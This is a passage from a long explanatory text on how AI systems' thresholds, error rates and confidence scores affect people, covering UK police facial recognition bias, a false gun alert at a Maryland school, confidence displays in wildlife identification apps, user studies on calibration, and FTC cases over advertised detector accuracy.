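UK forces run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, using software from Cognitec. In December 2025, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) revealed a dispute over the software's threshold. Police chiefs had learned in September 2024, from a National Physical Laboratory review, that the software produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

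#### Error rates by group

The Home Office published the laboratory's full results in December 2025. The laboratory had photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 police photos, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and White people. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's photo in the gallery and 3,914 without it. In the table, a false match is a search for someone not in the gallery that returned at least one other person's photo.

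| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

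At a threshold of 0.80, false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women. That ratio is imprecise because the White women's rate of 0.1% represents about one search. The difference is not in doubt, since the 95% range for Black women runs from about 5% to 15%. The false match rate was 4.0% for Asian people, compared with 0.04% for White people, and 5.2% for people in their twenties, compared with 0.1% for those over 41.

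A threshold of 0.90 removed the false matches but created a new gap in detection rates, with the software finding 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the White volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. Misses and false matches also harm different people. A miss helps an unknown suspect escape, while a false match can send the police to someone whose only connection to the crime is an old custody photo.

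The mix of people the police search for also matters. The laboratory reweighted its results to match arrest figures for England and Wales. White men accounted for about 69% of those arrests but 29% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.70. Black women accounted for 1% of the arrests and 9% of the false top matches.

#### What the higher threshold cost

According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the higher threshold cut the share of searches that gave a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number with a potential match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit".

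Wilding and Boffey don't report how many of the missing leads were correct, so it is unclear how much the police lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of correct matches found by only seven percentage points. If the same was true of police photos, most of the missing leads were false and the police lost little. But the laboratory's photos were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and stills from security cameras are usually much worse. Correct matches from bad stills tend to score lower, so the higher threshold probably also removed many correct leads. The police could find out by counting the correct and false leads at each threshold in a sample of old searches where they later identified the person.

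A threshold of 0.85 was a possible compromise. On the laboratory's photos, it produced less than a tenth as many false matches as 0.80, and the share of correct matches it found was 1.6 percentage points lower.

#### What the public and the regulator knew

The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office's summary gives a rate of over 99% for finding the right person at the operational setting. The laboratory's table reaches that rate only at thresholds of 0.80 or below, which suggests the police use one in that range. The real gallery is about a hundred times the size of the test gallery. If it held the same mix of faces, a search at 0.80 for someone who wasn't in it would return about three strangers on average.

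The data regulator had not known about the bias either. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had told the office until the week before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported that the police were using version 5.5 of the software when the current one was 5.9, and that Cognitec claimed to have greatly reduced the bias between the two versions. The Home Office had by then bought a different algorithm, which it said could run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and planned to test it in early 2026.

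UK police also use live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. No law sets the threshold, so it varies by force. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police use 0.64, while Essex Police have used 55 on a different supplier's scale.

### From a false match to an arrest

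By November 2025, UK forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. But Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match. They also report that live cameras in London misidentified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner. He says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was, and he is suing the Metropolitan Police.

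In the United States, false matches have led to arrests. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face search had linked a poor-quality still from the shop's security video to his old driving-licence photo, and a security contractor who hadn't witnessed the theft had then picked him out of a photo line-up. In 2024 the city settled his lawsuit and agreed to stop making arrests based only on a face search, or on a line-up held directly after one.

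The line-up added almost no evidence, though it appeared to corroborate the match. A face search picks out the people in a large gallery who look most like the suspect, so a witness or an officer who then compares faces is likely to find a strong resemblance even when the match is wrong. The same weakness affects the main UK safeguard, in which a trained operator and then an investigating officer look at each potential match. They will reject the obvious errors but may accept close lookalikes, which are the dangerous ones.

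### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had just finished a bag of Doritos. The Baltimore Banner reported that police arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed and searched him, and found only the empty bag.

The school system uses Omnilert, software that looks for guns in the pictures from its security cameras. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives no confidence score for the alert, only the following events:

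- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issued an alert for review.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety managers and a school safety specialist from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

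The reviewers had rightly decided within two minutes to cancel the alert. But the software had sent it to 15 people, ten of them in the police department, and the principal missed the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of a state inspector general's report, the principal had opened the alert from a text message and was enlarging the video on a phone, which could hide the message that followed. The precinct then heard that there was a person with a weapon, although the alert was uncertain and had already been cancelled.

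A company spokesperson attributed the alert to the lighting on the packet, while the inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand.

Since 2023 the system had sent thousands of alerts, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. That is about what we would expect when guns are rare and the software checks so many images. The school system has more than 7,000 cameras. If the software checked one frame a second from each for eight hours, it would check about 200 million frames a day, and one false alarm per 10 million frames would mean 20 a day. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but increase the risk of missing a gun. *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* (2022), a report by the school district EUSD, records a Miss in which one camera gave no detections at all, though an officer had held up a weapon well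 within the advertised range.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found that the software "did not show any bias", reasoning that it considers moving objects and not a person's race. That reasoning is weak because software can make more errors on one group without using race as an input, as the UK test shows for faces. To settle the question, someone would have to count false alarms by group among the thousands of past alerts.

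The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing text messages with the Omnilert app, and training staff twice a year. These changes address the problem better than a new threshold would, because the alert was reviewed properly but communication about it failed.

### Comparing the remedies

A legal cap on the false match rate would be better than a fixed minimum threshold. The cap would apply to every large demographic group, measured on photos and a gallery like those the police use, and each force would have to find the threshold that met it. A fixed minimum is the simplest rule to write and check, and Amazon's Matt Wood suggested in 2018 that the government could specify the level for police. But the same number would mean something different for every algorithm, and it would go out of date when a supplier released a new version or the gallery grew.

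Passing the scores to investigators avoids a hard cut-off. A detective could have seen the correct match at 96.03% and known that it was weaker than one at 99.9%. But the detective might misread that score as a 96% chance of guilt. Without the gallery size and the error rates for similar photos, the score can only rank the leads from a single search.

#### Likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists have a more careful way to express what a score is worth:

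$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{same person})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{different people})}$$

This likelihood ratio multiplies the odds based on the other evidence, just as the factor of 9 did for the webcap detector at a new base rate. Suppose a score is a million times as likely for two photos of one person as for photos of two people. If any of 10 million people could be the culprit, the odds that the matched person is the culprit are 1 to 10, a probability of 9%. If other evidence has narrowed the field to 1,000 people, the odds are about 1,000 to 1. An examiner can report the ratio and let the court weigh the other evidence.

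The ratio is reliable only for searches similar to those used to measure it. In the UK test at a threshold of 0.80, the software found Black women 99.4% of the time when they were in the gallery and returned a stranger 9.9% of the time when they weren't. A match was therefore about 10 times as likely if the woman was in the gallery as if she wasn't. For Black men the ratio was about 250. A single ratio for everybody would overstate the evidence in searches for Black women, and one measured on sharp photos would overstate it for blurred stills.

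#### Corroboration and annual tests

A corroboration rule doesn't require anyone to interpret a score. Under UK police policy, search results already count as intelligence, and investigators should seek other evidence before acting. The rule protects people only if that other evidence, such as phone records or proof that the person was in town, doesn't depend on appearance. It also does little for people whom the police only stop or question.

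The *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (H.R. 4695), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require both corroboration and testing. Under section 102(d), a match could not be the sole basis of probable cause for a search, an arrest or other police action. Section 101 would require a court order for most facial recognition searches and limit those orders to serious offences.

Section 106 would bar police from using a system unless it undergoes two tests a year. One is a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) benchmark that measures accuracy and differences by race, ethnicity, gender and age. The other, run by an independent body under field conditions with the settings police typically use, must also measure how human reviewers affect accuracy. Summaries of both would go online. UK police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, but the Home Office didn't publish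 the laboratory's full results until December 2025. A duty to post test results every year could have shortened that wait.

The bill sets no numerical threshold. It calls for "a sufficiently high level of accuracy" but doesn't make clear who defines that level, since one clause refers to NIST's determination and another requires the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division to issue a rule. The bill doesn't cover weapon detectors, so it would have changed nothing at Kenwood High School.

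Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July 2025, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. The tracking service LegiScan showed no further action as of September 2026.

Section 108 would give an arrested person the probe photo, any changes police made to it, the accuracy reports and the ranked list of candidates. It doesn't expressly require disclosure of the scores or the threshold. A defence lawyer could learn that the client came first on the list, but perhaps not whether the score was 0.95 or 0.71.

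## Showing confidence to the people who use the system

iNaturalist is an online service where people post photos of wild plants, animals and fungi and help one another identify them. Its classifier suggests names for each photo, and since at least 2018 users have asked to see how sure it is. In October of that year, Begley (2018), in *Technical question on Computer Vision Suggestion Tool*, described a honey fungus he had photographed in Oregon. The classifier named it correctly, but its second suggestion was a related mushroom that, he said, grows only east of the Rocky Mountains. He thought a confidence score would help novices, who seldom check where a species lives.

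Other users made the same request on the service's forum, in *Computer Vision should tell us how sure it is of its suggestions*. In October 2019 one of them, bouteloua (2019), linked to an explanation in *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* by Ken-ichi Ueda, a co-founder of iNaturalist. Ueda wrote that the model gives each suggestion a score between 0 and 1, which he understood as a way to rank suggestions, not a measure of confidence or probability. He said iNaturalist hid the score because people would find it "way too tempting" to read it as confidence, and would rely on "the cryptic opinion of this black box" instead of their own judgement.

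The website used words instead, such as "We're pretty sure it's in this family", followed by a ranked list. A user in the request thread looked up the hidden scores for three ant photos. For a red imported fire ant, the family "ants" scored 100, but the top suggestion below it was a wrong genus at 50, and the right species wasn't among the eight suggestions. The user argued that without visible scores, the top choice in a bad list looks the same as the top choice in a good one. But the examples also support Ueda. For an eastern black carpenter ant, the classifier gave a wrong species 64 and the right one 7, and a novice might well have trusted the higher score.

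iNaturalist changed its position in stages. A test version of its new iPhone app rated suggestions on a scale from 1 to 5, shown as dots. A later test version added a simplified mode, announced in iNaturalist's *New setting available for simplified observation flow*, and one user who tried it praised "the confidence in percent". The full app came out in April 2025. Version 1.0.3 followed in May, and its release notes, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of iNaturalistReactNative*, include the line "Use percentages instead of confidence dots". The summary of that month's changes from iNaturalist (2025) doesn't mention the switch or give a reason for it. Android users still lacked the percentages when Bora, in *Feature parity request*, asked for them, although iNaturalist was preparing to test the new app on Android.

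### What iNaturalist's percentage measures

Someone replying to Bora asked whether nine out of ten suggestions marked 90% should turn out to be right. Other users give the fullest explanation of the percentage in *Iphone app AI percentages*. They say the app takes a score for visual match, weights it by how well each species fits the location, and rescales the results to total 100%. The percentage for a genus is the sum of the percentages for its species. In one example, a trillium species had 29.9% and its genus had 84.2%.

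If that is right, the location weighting resembles the base-rate correction described earlier for the mushroom app, and may have made the number closer to a probability than the visual score alone. But like the mushroom app's scores, the percentages include no probability for species the model hasn't learned. One participant in the 2019 debate gave the example of *Astragalus*, a plant genus in which the model might cover about 40 species while some 1,600 others exist.

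A sceptical user listed the scores a system gave when it named the plants in 11 photos. Ten of the names were right, so the accuracy was 91%, close to the average score of 92%. But 11 photos are too few to show that the scores are well calibrated, because the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. Checking that would take the same test on thousands of photos, with separate results for each kind of organism.

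### What green means for a liverwort

iRecord, a British service for wildlife records, shows its classifiers' scores as colours: red for 0–39%, amber for 40–69% and green for 70–100%. The app displays the three highest-scoring names. Skinner and Hutchinson, in *Image recognition in iRecord*, explain that the score depends heavily on the model and its training photos, so reading it as the chance of a correct identification is risky. They adopted the colours to reduce the risk from overconfident scores.

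They have also published a test of the main classifier on more than 6.2 million images of almost 18,000 species, taken from accepted records verified before January 2026. The first suggestion was right for 83% of images, and the right species was among the first three for 89%. Accuracy varied greatly between groups.

| Group | First suggestion right |
|---|---|
| Moths | 92% |
| Butterflies | 87% |
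| Mosses | 14% |
| Liverworts | 10% |

These figures give common species more weight because people photograph them more often. When every species counted equally, the figure for moths fell from 92% to 80%. Even the lower figures may be too high. iRecord supplies verified photos to the classifier's developers every year, so some test images may also have been used in training. Accepted records also exclude photos that a human verifier could not identify.

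Skinner and Hutchinson report that answers with higher scores were more often right, but they don't say how often the answers shown in each colour were right. Suppose the classifier shows green for 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones in every group. Out of 1,000 moth photos, 736 right answers and 16 wrong ones would be green, so a green answer would be right 98% of the time. Out of 1,000 liverwort photos, 80 right answers and 180 wrong ones would be green, so a green answer would be right only 31% of the time.

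The real figure for liverworts might be much better if the classifier rarely gives them green. Only 10% of its first suggestions for liverworts are right, so for green answers to be right at least 70% of the time, at most one liverwort photo in seven could be green. iRecord could check this from its own records, which since March 2025 have included the classifier's suggestions, whether the recorder chose the same name, and whether a verifier accepted it.

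If a 75% score is too high, showing it as green is misleading too, and the colour also hides the difference between 70% and 99%. iRecord could instead base green on past results, for example by showing it only at scores where at least nine in ten suggestions for that species group have proved right. Liverworts might then never get a green, which would be useful for recorders to know.

### Three things a display might improve

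In the 2019 debate, an iNaturalist user suggested showing scores to a random selection of people and comparing their identifications with everyone else's. Researchers have run similar experiments on other tasks, but they have measured different outcomes: whether showing confidence matches people's trust to the system's reliability, so that they rely on it more when it is more likely to be right; whether it reduces over-reliance, so that they follow fewer wrong answers; and whether it improves their final decisions.

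Confidence scores can help people judge when to trust a system and follow fewer of its mistakes, yet still make their decisions less accurate overall. Suppose a mushroom identification app is right on 90% of clear photos and 50% of blurred ones, and a forager takes equal numbers of each. If she copies every answer, she is right 70% of the time. If the app shows her accurate confidence scores, she copies its answers for the clear photos and identifies the mushrooms in the blurred ones herself. If she gets 80% of those right, her overall accuracy rises to 85%. If she gets 40% right, it falls to 65%, even though she now trusts the app when it is reliable and follows fewer of its mistakes.

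#### Better-placed trust without better decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment in which 72 people recruited online used census details to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant made predictions for 40 more, choosing each time between their own prediction and a model's. Some participants also saw a sentence giving the model's confidence, such as "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The researchers had checked that the model was well calibrated, and they chose equal numbers of cases from each confidence level.

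When people were not shown the model's confidence, they switched to its answer about equally often whether that confidence was low or high. When they were shown it, they switched much more often if it was above 80%. This effect was statistically significant. Their trust matched the model's reliability better, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Participants were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, because the cases where the model did poorly were also hard for them. A low score was a good reason to doubt the model's prediction, but participants had no better prediction to replace it with. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores would help more where people have information the model lacks. They tried to create such a case by withholding marital status from one version of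 the model, but this made no significant difference. That version was almost as accurate as the full one, so knowing marital status may have given participants too little advantage.

The researchers also gave nine other people a chart of how each attribute had affected the prediction. The chart improved neither trust nor accuracy, though a group of nine is too small to detect anything but a large effect.

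Later work gives further reasons why information about reliability may not change decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that a system had been right about 76% of the time. They answered alone, then saw its answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy reached 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. If the cases were typical, they would have done far better by copying the system every time. The more confident people were at the start, the less likely they were to accept a conflicting answer. The published statistics imply that the study had only about 27 participants. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with computer partners, found that displayed confidence didn't strongly predict whether people switched answers, and that the quality of the explanation mattered substantially.

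Showing confidence scores has helped more in some medical settings. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which assistance improved diagnoses more when it included confidence scores. Unlike the people guessing incomes, doctors can often check a doubtful score against the patient's history and an examination.

#### What happens when the number is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the danger that worried iNaturalist's staff. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photos, with three choices for each. Participants answered, saw the system's suggestion and a confidence percentage, and answered again. The system was right 70% of the time for all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

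| Average stated confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy | Noticed the score was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

Confidence scores that were ten points too high or too low removed about 40% of the system's benefit. People with the overconfident version followed more wrong suggestions, and those with the underconfident version rejected more correct ones. Most didn't notice the error, and the three groups reported similar trust in the system, so a developer who relied on satisfaction surveys would have missed the problem.

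In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the system was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters now recognised the problem. People warned of overconfidence followed fewer wrong suggestions, but they also rejected more right ones, and their final answers didn't improve significantly. A notice saying "this app tends to be overconfident" would probably have the same result, because it doesn't tell users how much to lower the score. Correcting the score before displaying it makes that adjustment for them.

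People can learn to correct for a misleading score under favourable conditions. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people one-second animations of coloured dots, along with a system's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the system was right and immediately learned the truth. The colours were equally common, so participants could rely only on the confidence score. Over 50 rounds, their accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident system and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one, about the same final level as with ordinary scores. When high confidence meant the system was probably wrong, they reached only 69%, and 44% of them never learned the pattern.

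Participants began by assuming that a system reporting 50% was right about 65% of the time. They corrected this assumption because they could see every mistake within seconds. Foragers rarely get such feedback. An iNaturalist user gets some when other people confirm or correct an identification, but would need to learn separately what a 90% score means for moths and for liverworts. The experiment's scores were also unusually informative, since a perfect judge could have used them to reach 97% accuracy.

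#### Whether to adjust for how people read probabilities

A calibrated score may still have the wrong effect if people don't treat 90% as 90%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 150 people deciding whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of rain and 175 deciding whether to approve loans. Isotonic regression cut the rain model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008. But people who saw recalibrated scores reported no more trust than those who saw raw ones, and their actions tracked the predictions about as closely.

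The second finding is weaker than it sounds. The researchers measured the correlation between the predictions and people's actions, which mainly reflects whether people respond more strongly to higher numbers. Isotonic regression leaves the order of the numbers almost unchanged, so any change in correlation would be hard to detect even if people were choosing better moments to cancel. Each version also had only 30 or 35 participants.

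Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the calibrated scores using a formula from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight people give it, and γ was 0.71, a value estimated from an earlier survey of Americans. By this formula, people treat a stated 90% as 79%. The method inverts the formula, so it displays about 90% when the true probability is 79%. In both tasks, people's actions then tracked the predictions significantly more closely than with the calibrated scores alone.

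The same paper cites a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which showing people inflated confidence scores improved their accuracy. That seems to contradict the city-photo experiment. A plausible explanation is that inflated scores help people who would otherwise ignore good advice and harm people who already rely on advice too much. A developer rarely knows which kind of person is using the system, and an adjusted score would also fail the calibration test. For a published score, it is better to show the calibrated number and change the explanation around it.

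### What people take a confidence score to mean

For *When Should I Trust This?*, the largest recent study, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One, who thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

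People who take that last reading treat a cue for caution as a reason not to check. Others used the score as intended, to decide how much research to do themselves. They could forgive low confidence in a right answer, but high confidence in a wrong answer would put them off the product. Most people in the survey said they checked chatbot answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at sources, and less by using the chatbot's confidence information.

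For questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine, the experiment compared confidence shown as percentages, labels or bubbles with two displays based on sources and with no indicator. The displays had a small effect on what people thought of the answer, and the effect disappeared once they learned whether it was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever display they saw. The researchers measured impressions such as trust and perceived accuracy, so the results don't show which display would lead to better decisions.

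### Choosing a display

#### A percentage

A percentage gives the most detail, and Zhang and colleagues showed that people can use it to decide when to rely on a system. The percentage needs to be calibrated and presented with a statement of the event it refers to. Their wording, that the system is correct N times out of 10 on similar cases, meets both requirements and rules out most of the misreadings in the chatbot interviews. A mushroom app could display "Of identifications like this one, about 9 in 10 are right".

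A displayed confidence score shouldn't be more precise than the test behind it can support. iNaturalist users have complained about figures such as 99.8%. Telling 99.8% accuracy from 99.7% would require checking roughly 10,000 photos with that score, so rounding to the nearest 5 or 10 percentage points is more honest for most products.

#### A coloured band or label

Bands suit scores that are good enough to separate strong answers from weak ones but not to support an exact figure. They are quick to read and can correspond to actions, such as "record it" or "ask an expert". Their main weakness is that the developer chooses the boundaries and users can't see what they are based on. iRecord at least publishes its boundaries. Publishing how often answers of each colour are right in each group would help users more.

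#### Words

Words avoid false precision, but people attach very different probabilities to the same phrase. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer introduced in various ways:

| Introduction | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

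Every figure is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the 28-point gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" is large for a change of one word. One iNaturalist user said "pretty sure" gave the classifier false authority, while another liked it as a reminder that the identification wasn't certain.

First-person hedges are among the few displays of confidence shown to both reduce over-reliance and improve final decisions. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions and showed them answers from an imaginary search engine. When the answers began with a first-person hedge, people agreed with them less and gave more accurate answers themselves, apparently because they followed fewer wrong ones. An impersonal hedge, "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that may have been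 due to chance.

A chatbot's ordinary style can mislead people even when it makes no explicit claim of confidence. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge from a model's explanation how likely its answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations raised their estimates even though the answers were no better. When the researchers matched the wording to confidence computed from the model's token probabilities, people's estimates became more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer who expresses confidence in words should therefore choose a few fixed phrases, tie each to a tested range of scores, and prevent the model from using others.

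#### A ranked list or prediction set

A ranked list shows people the alternatives, which matters when the second name is a deadly webcap. But the order doesn't show how far ahead the first name is, as the ant photos illustrate, so a ranked list works best with scores. Even scores may not help. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Barbosa and colleagues in which showing people the probabilities of different animals in ambiguous photos didn't significantly improve trust, and sometimes made them more sceptical.

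Prediction sets vary in length, and a longer set indicates more doubt. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people classified more accurately with these sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Dongping Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a narrower benefit. On easy images, people did as well or better with a single answer or a fixed-length list. Prediction sets helped with images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were short. This is promising for foragers in unfamiliar woods, although the sets' guarantee may not hold there.

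#### Abstention

Withholding doubtful answers keeps people from following them, but some of those answers would have been right. People may also overreact to milder warnings. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

A species classifier can partly abstain by giving a broader name, such as the genus. For the carpenter ant photo, iNaturalist's model gave the wrong species with a score of 64 but the right genus with a score of 78. In iNaturalist's simplified mode, the app promotes a top suggestion only when confidence is high enough, so that other people have fewer mistakes to correct. But one identifier complained in *The role of CV in the new mobile app* that the new app named species of flies and ants that even experts struggle to tell apart in photos, while the old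 app had stopped at genus. For groups like those, stopping at genus would help more than adding a percentage to the species.

#### No number

Hiding a confidence score is defensible when nobody has tested it. But in the income experiment, people who saw no scores relied on the model just as much when it was close to guessing as when it was almost certain. The city-photo experiment shows that an inaccurate score is worse than an accurate one. Because it had no group without scores, it doesn't show whether iNaturalist was right to prefer showing no score to showing a raw one.

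iNaturalist is well placed to find out. When it introduced the simplified mode, nearly a million people a month were using its mobile apps, and other users check many of their identifications. Comparing iPhone users, who see percentages, with Android users, who don't, would be unreliable because the two apps differ in other ways. Randomly hiding the percentage from some iPhone users, as a user proposed years ago, would show whether it makes people choose the right name more often or only makes them feel surer of it.

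## Advertising an accuracy figure and describing the training data

Many buyers see an accuracy figure in an advertisement before they see any of the system's output. "98% accurate" is a performance disclosure without the metric or the test conditions, and buyers need both to know what the figure means.

### What "98% accurate" leaves open

Suppose a company sells a detector that labels essays as human-written or AI-written. A teacher runs it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written. The detector flags 98 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 that students wrote.

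| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays that it flags | 98 of 100 | 98% |
| Essays that it labels correctly | 908 of 1,000 | 91% |
| Flags that are right | 98 of 188 | 52% |

The company could truthfully advertise the 98%, but a teacher deciding whether to accuse a student needs the 52%.

The accuracy figure also depends on the score threshold for flagging an essay. At a lower threshold, the detector catches more AI-written essays but also wrongly flags more honest students. If an advertisement gives the share caught at one threshold and the false alarm rate at another, customers cannot get both results at once.

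The accuracy figure also depends on whose texts the company tested. A detector that does well on university essays may do badly on advertising copy, and a good average may include poor results for students writing in a second language.

Finally, the number of test cases determines how precise the figure is. For an observed accuracy a on n cases, a standard 95% range, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{a + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

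with z = 1.96. If the detector got 98 texts right out of 100, the range is about 93% to 99.4%. (Two standard errors either side, the rougher method used earlier for the mushroom app, would give an upper end above 100%.) The detector's true error rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 7%. With 980 right out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 97% to 98.7%. More cases reduce only the uncertainty due to chance, so a million university essays wouldn't show how the detector does on advertising copy.

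A claim could answer all these questions in one sentence, such as "In a 2026 test on 2,000 marketing texts, half of them AI-written, our detector flagged 91% of the AI-written texts and 3% of the others at its default setting."

### The duty to have evidence

In the United States, the main federal law on such claims is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it. Before a company makes a factual claim about its product, it must have evidence that provides a reasonable basis for the claim, which lawyers call substantiation.

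The duty applies to claims that a company makes. A company that advertises no accuracy figure doesn't have to substantiate one, and nothing in the doctrine obliges it to test its product and publish the results. The FTC can also act against misleading omissions, but it has to show that the omission would mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. (Some newer statutes do require disclosure whether or not a company advertises.)

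Vague praise is legally safer for a company than an accuracy figure. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) classes slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery, which is exaggeration that the FTC assumes ordinary customers don't take seriously. A claim of "98%" can be proved wrong, so the rule most affects companies that give figures. A cautious company might test its product properly or drop the figure, and either response complies with the law.

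Three FTC cases and one from Texas involved companies that gave an accuracy figure or made some other checkable claim. All four cases were settled, so no court decided whether the claims were false or how much evidence would have been enough.

### Workado: academic training, general claims

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold subscriptions to an AI Content Detector. It advertised 98% accuracy on text from sources including ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* reports that the company also offered a "pro" version that it said could make AI text undetectable.

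According to the FTC's complaint, Workado took the underlying model, "roberta-academic-detector", for free from Hugging Face, a public repository, and didn't build, train or fine-tune it. Workado claimed that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025), the complaint alleged that the developers had used only academic abstracts and ChatGPT output. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing text, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025).

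The model's developers had tested it on non-academic writing, where it caught 53.2% of AI-generated texts. Suppose that it catches 98% of academic ones, and that one-fifth of the AI-generated texts a customer checks are academic. The share it catches for that customer is

$$0.2 \times 98\% + 0.8 \times 53\% = 62\%$$

A customer whose texts were half academic would get about 76%. Only someone who checked nothing but academic texts would get the advertised figure.

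In the FTC's announcement, an FTC official said the detector "did no better than a coin toss". That may be unfair, because a coin toss would flag half of human-written texts as well as half of AI-written ones, and the FTC's published summaries don't say how often Workado's detector flagged human writing. But even if it never did, it would correctly label only 77% of an even mix of human and AI non-academic texts, which is too low to support the advertised accuracy.

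#### The order

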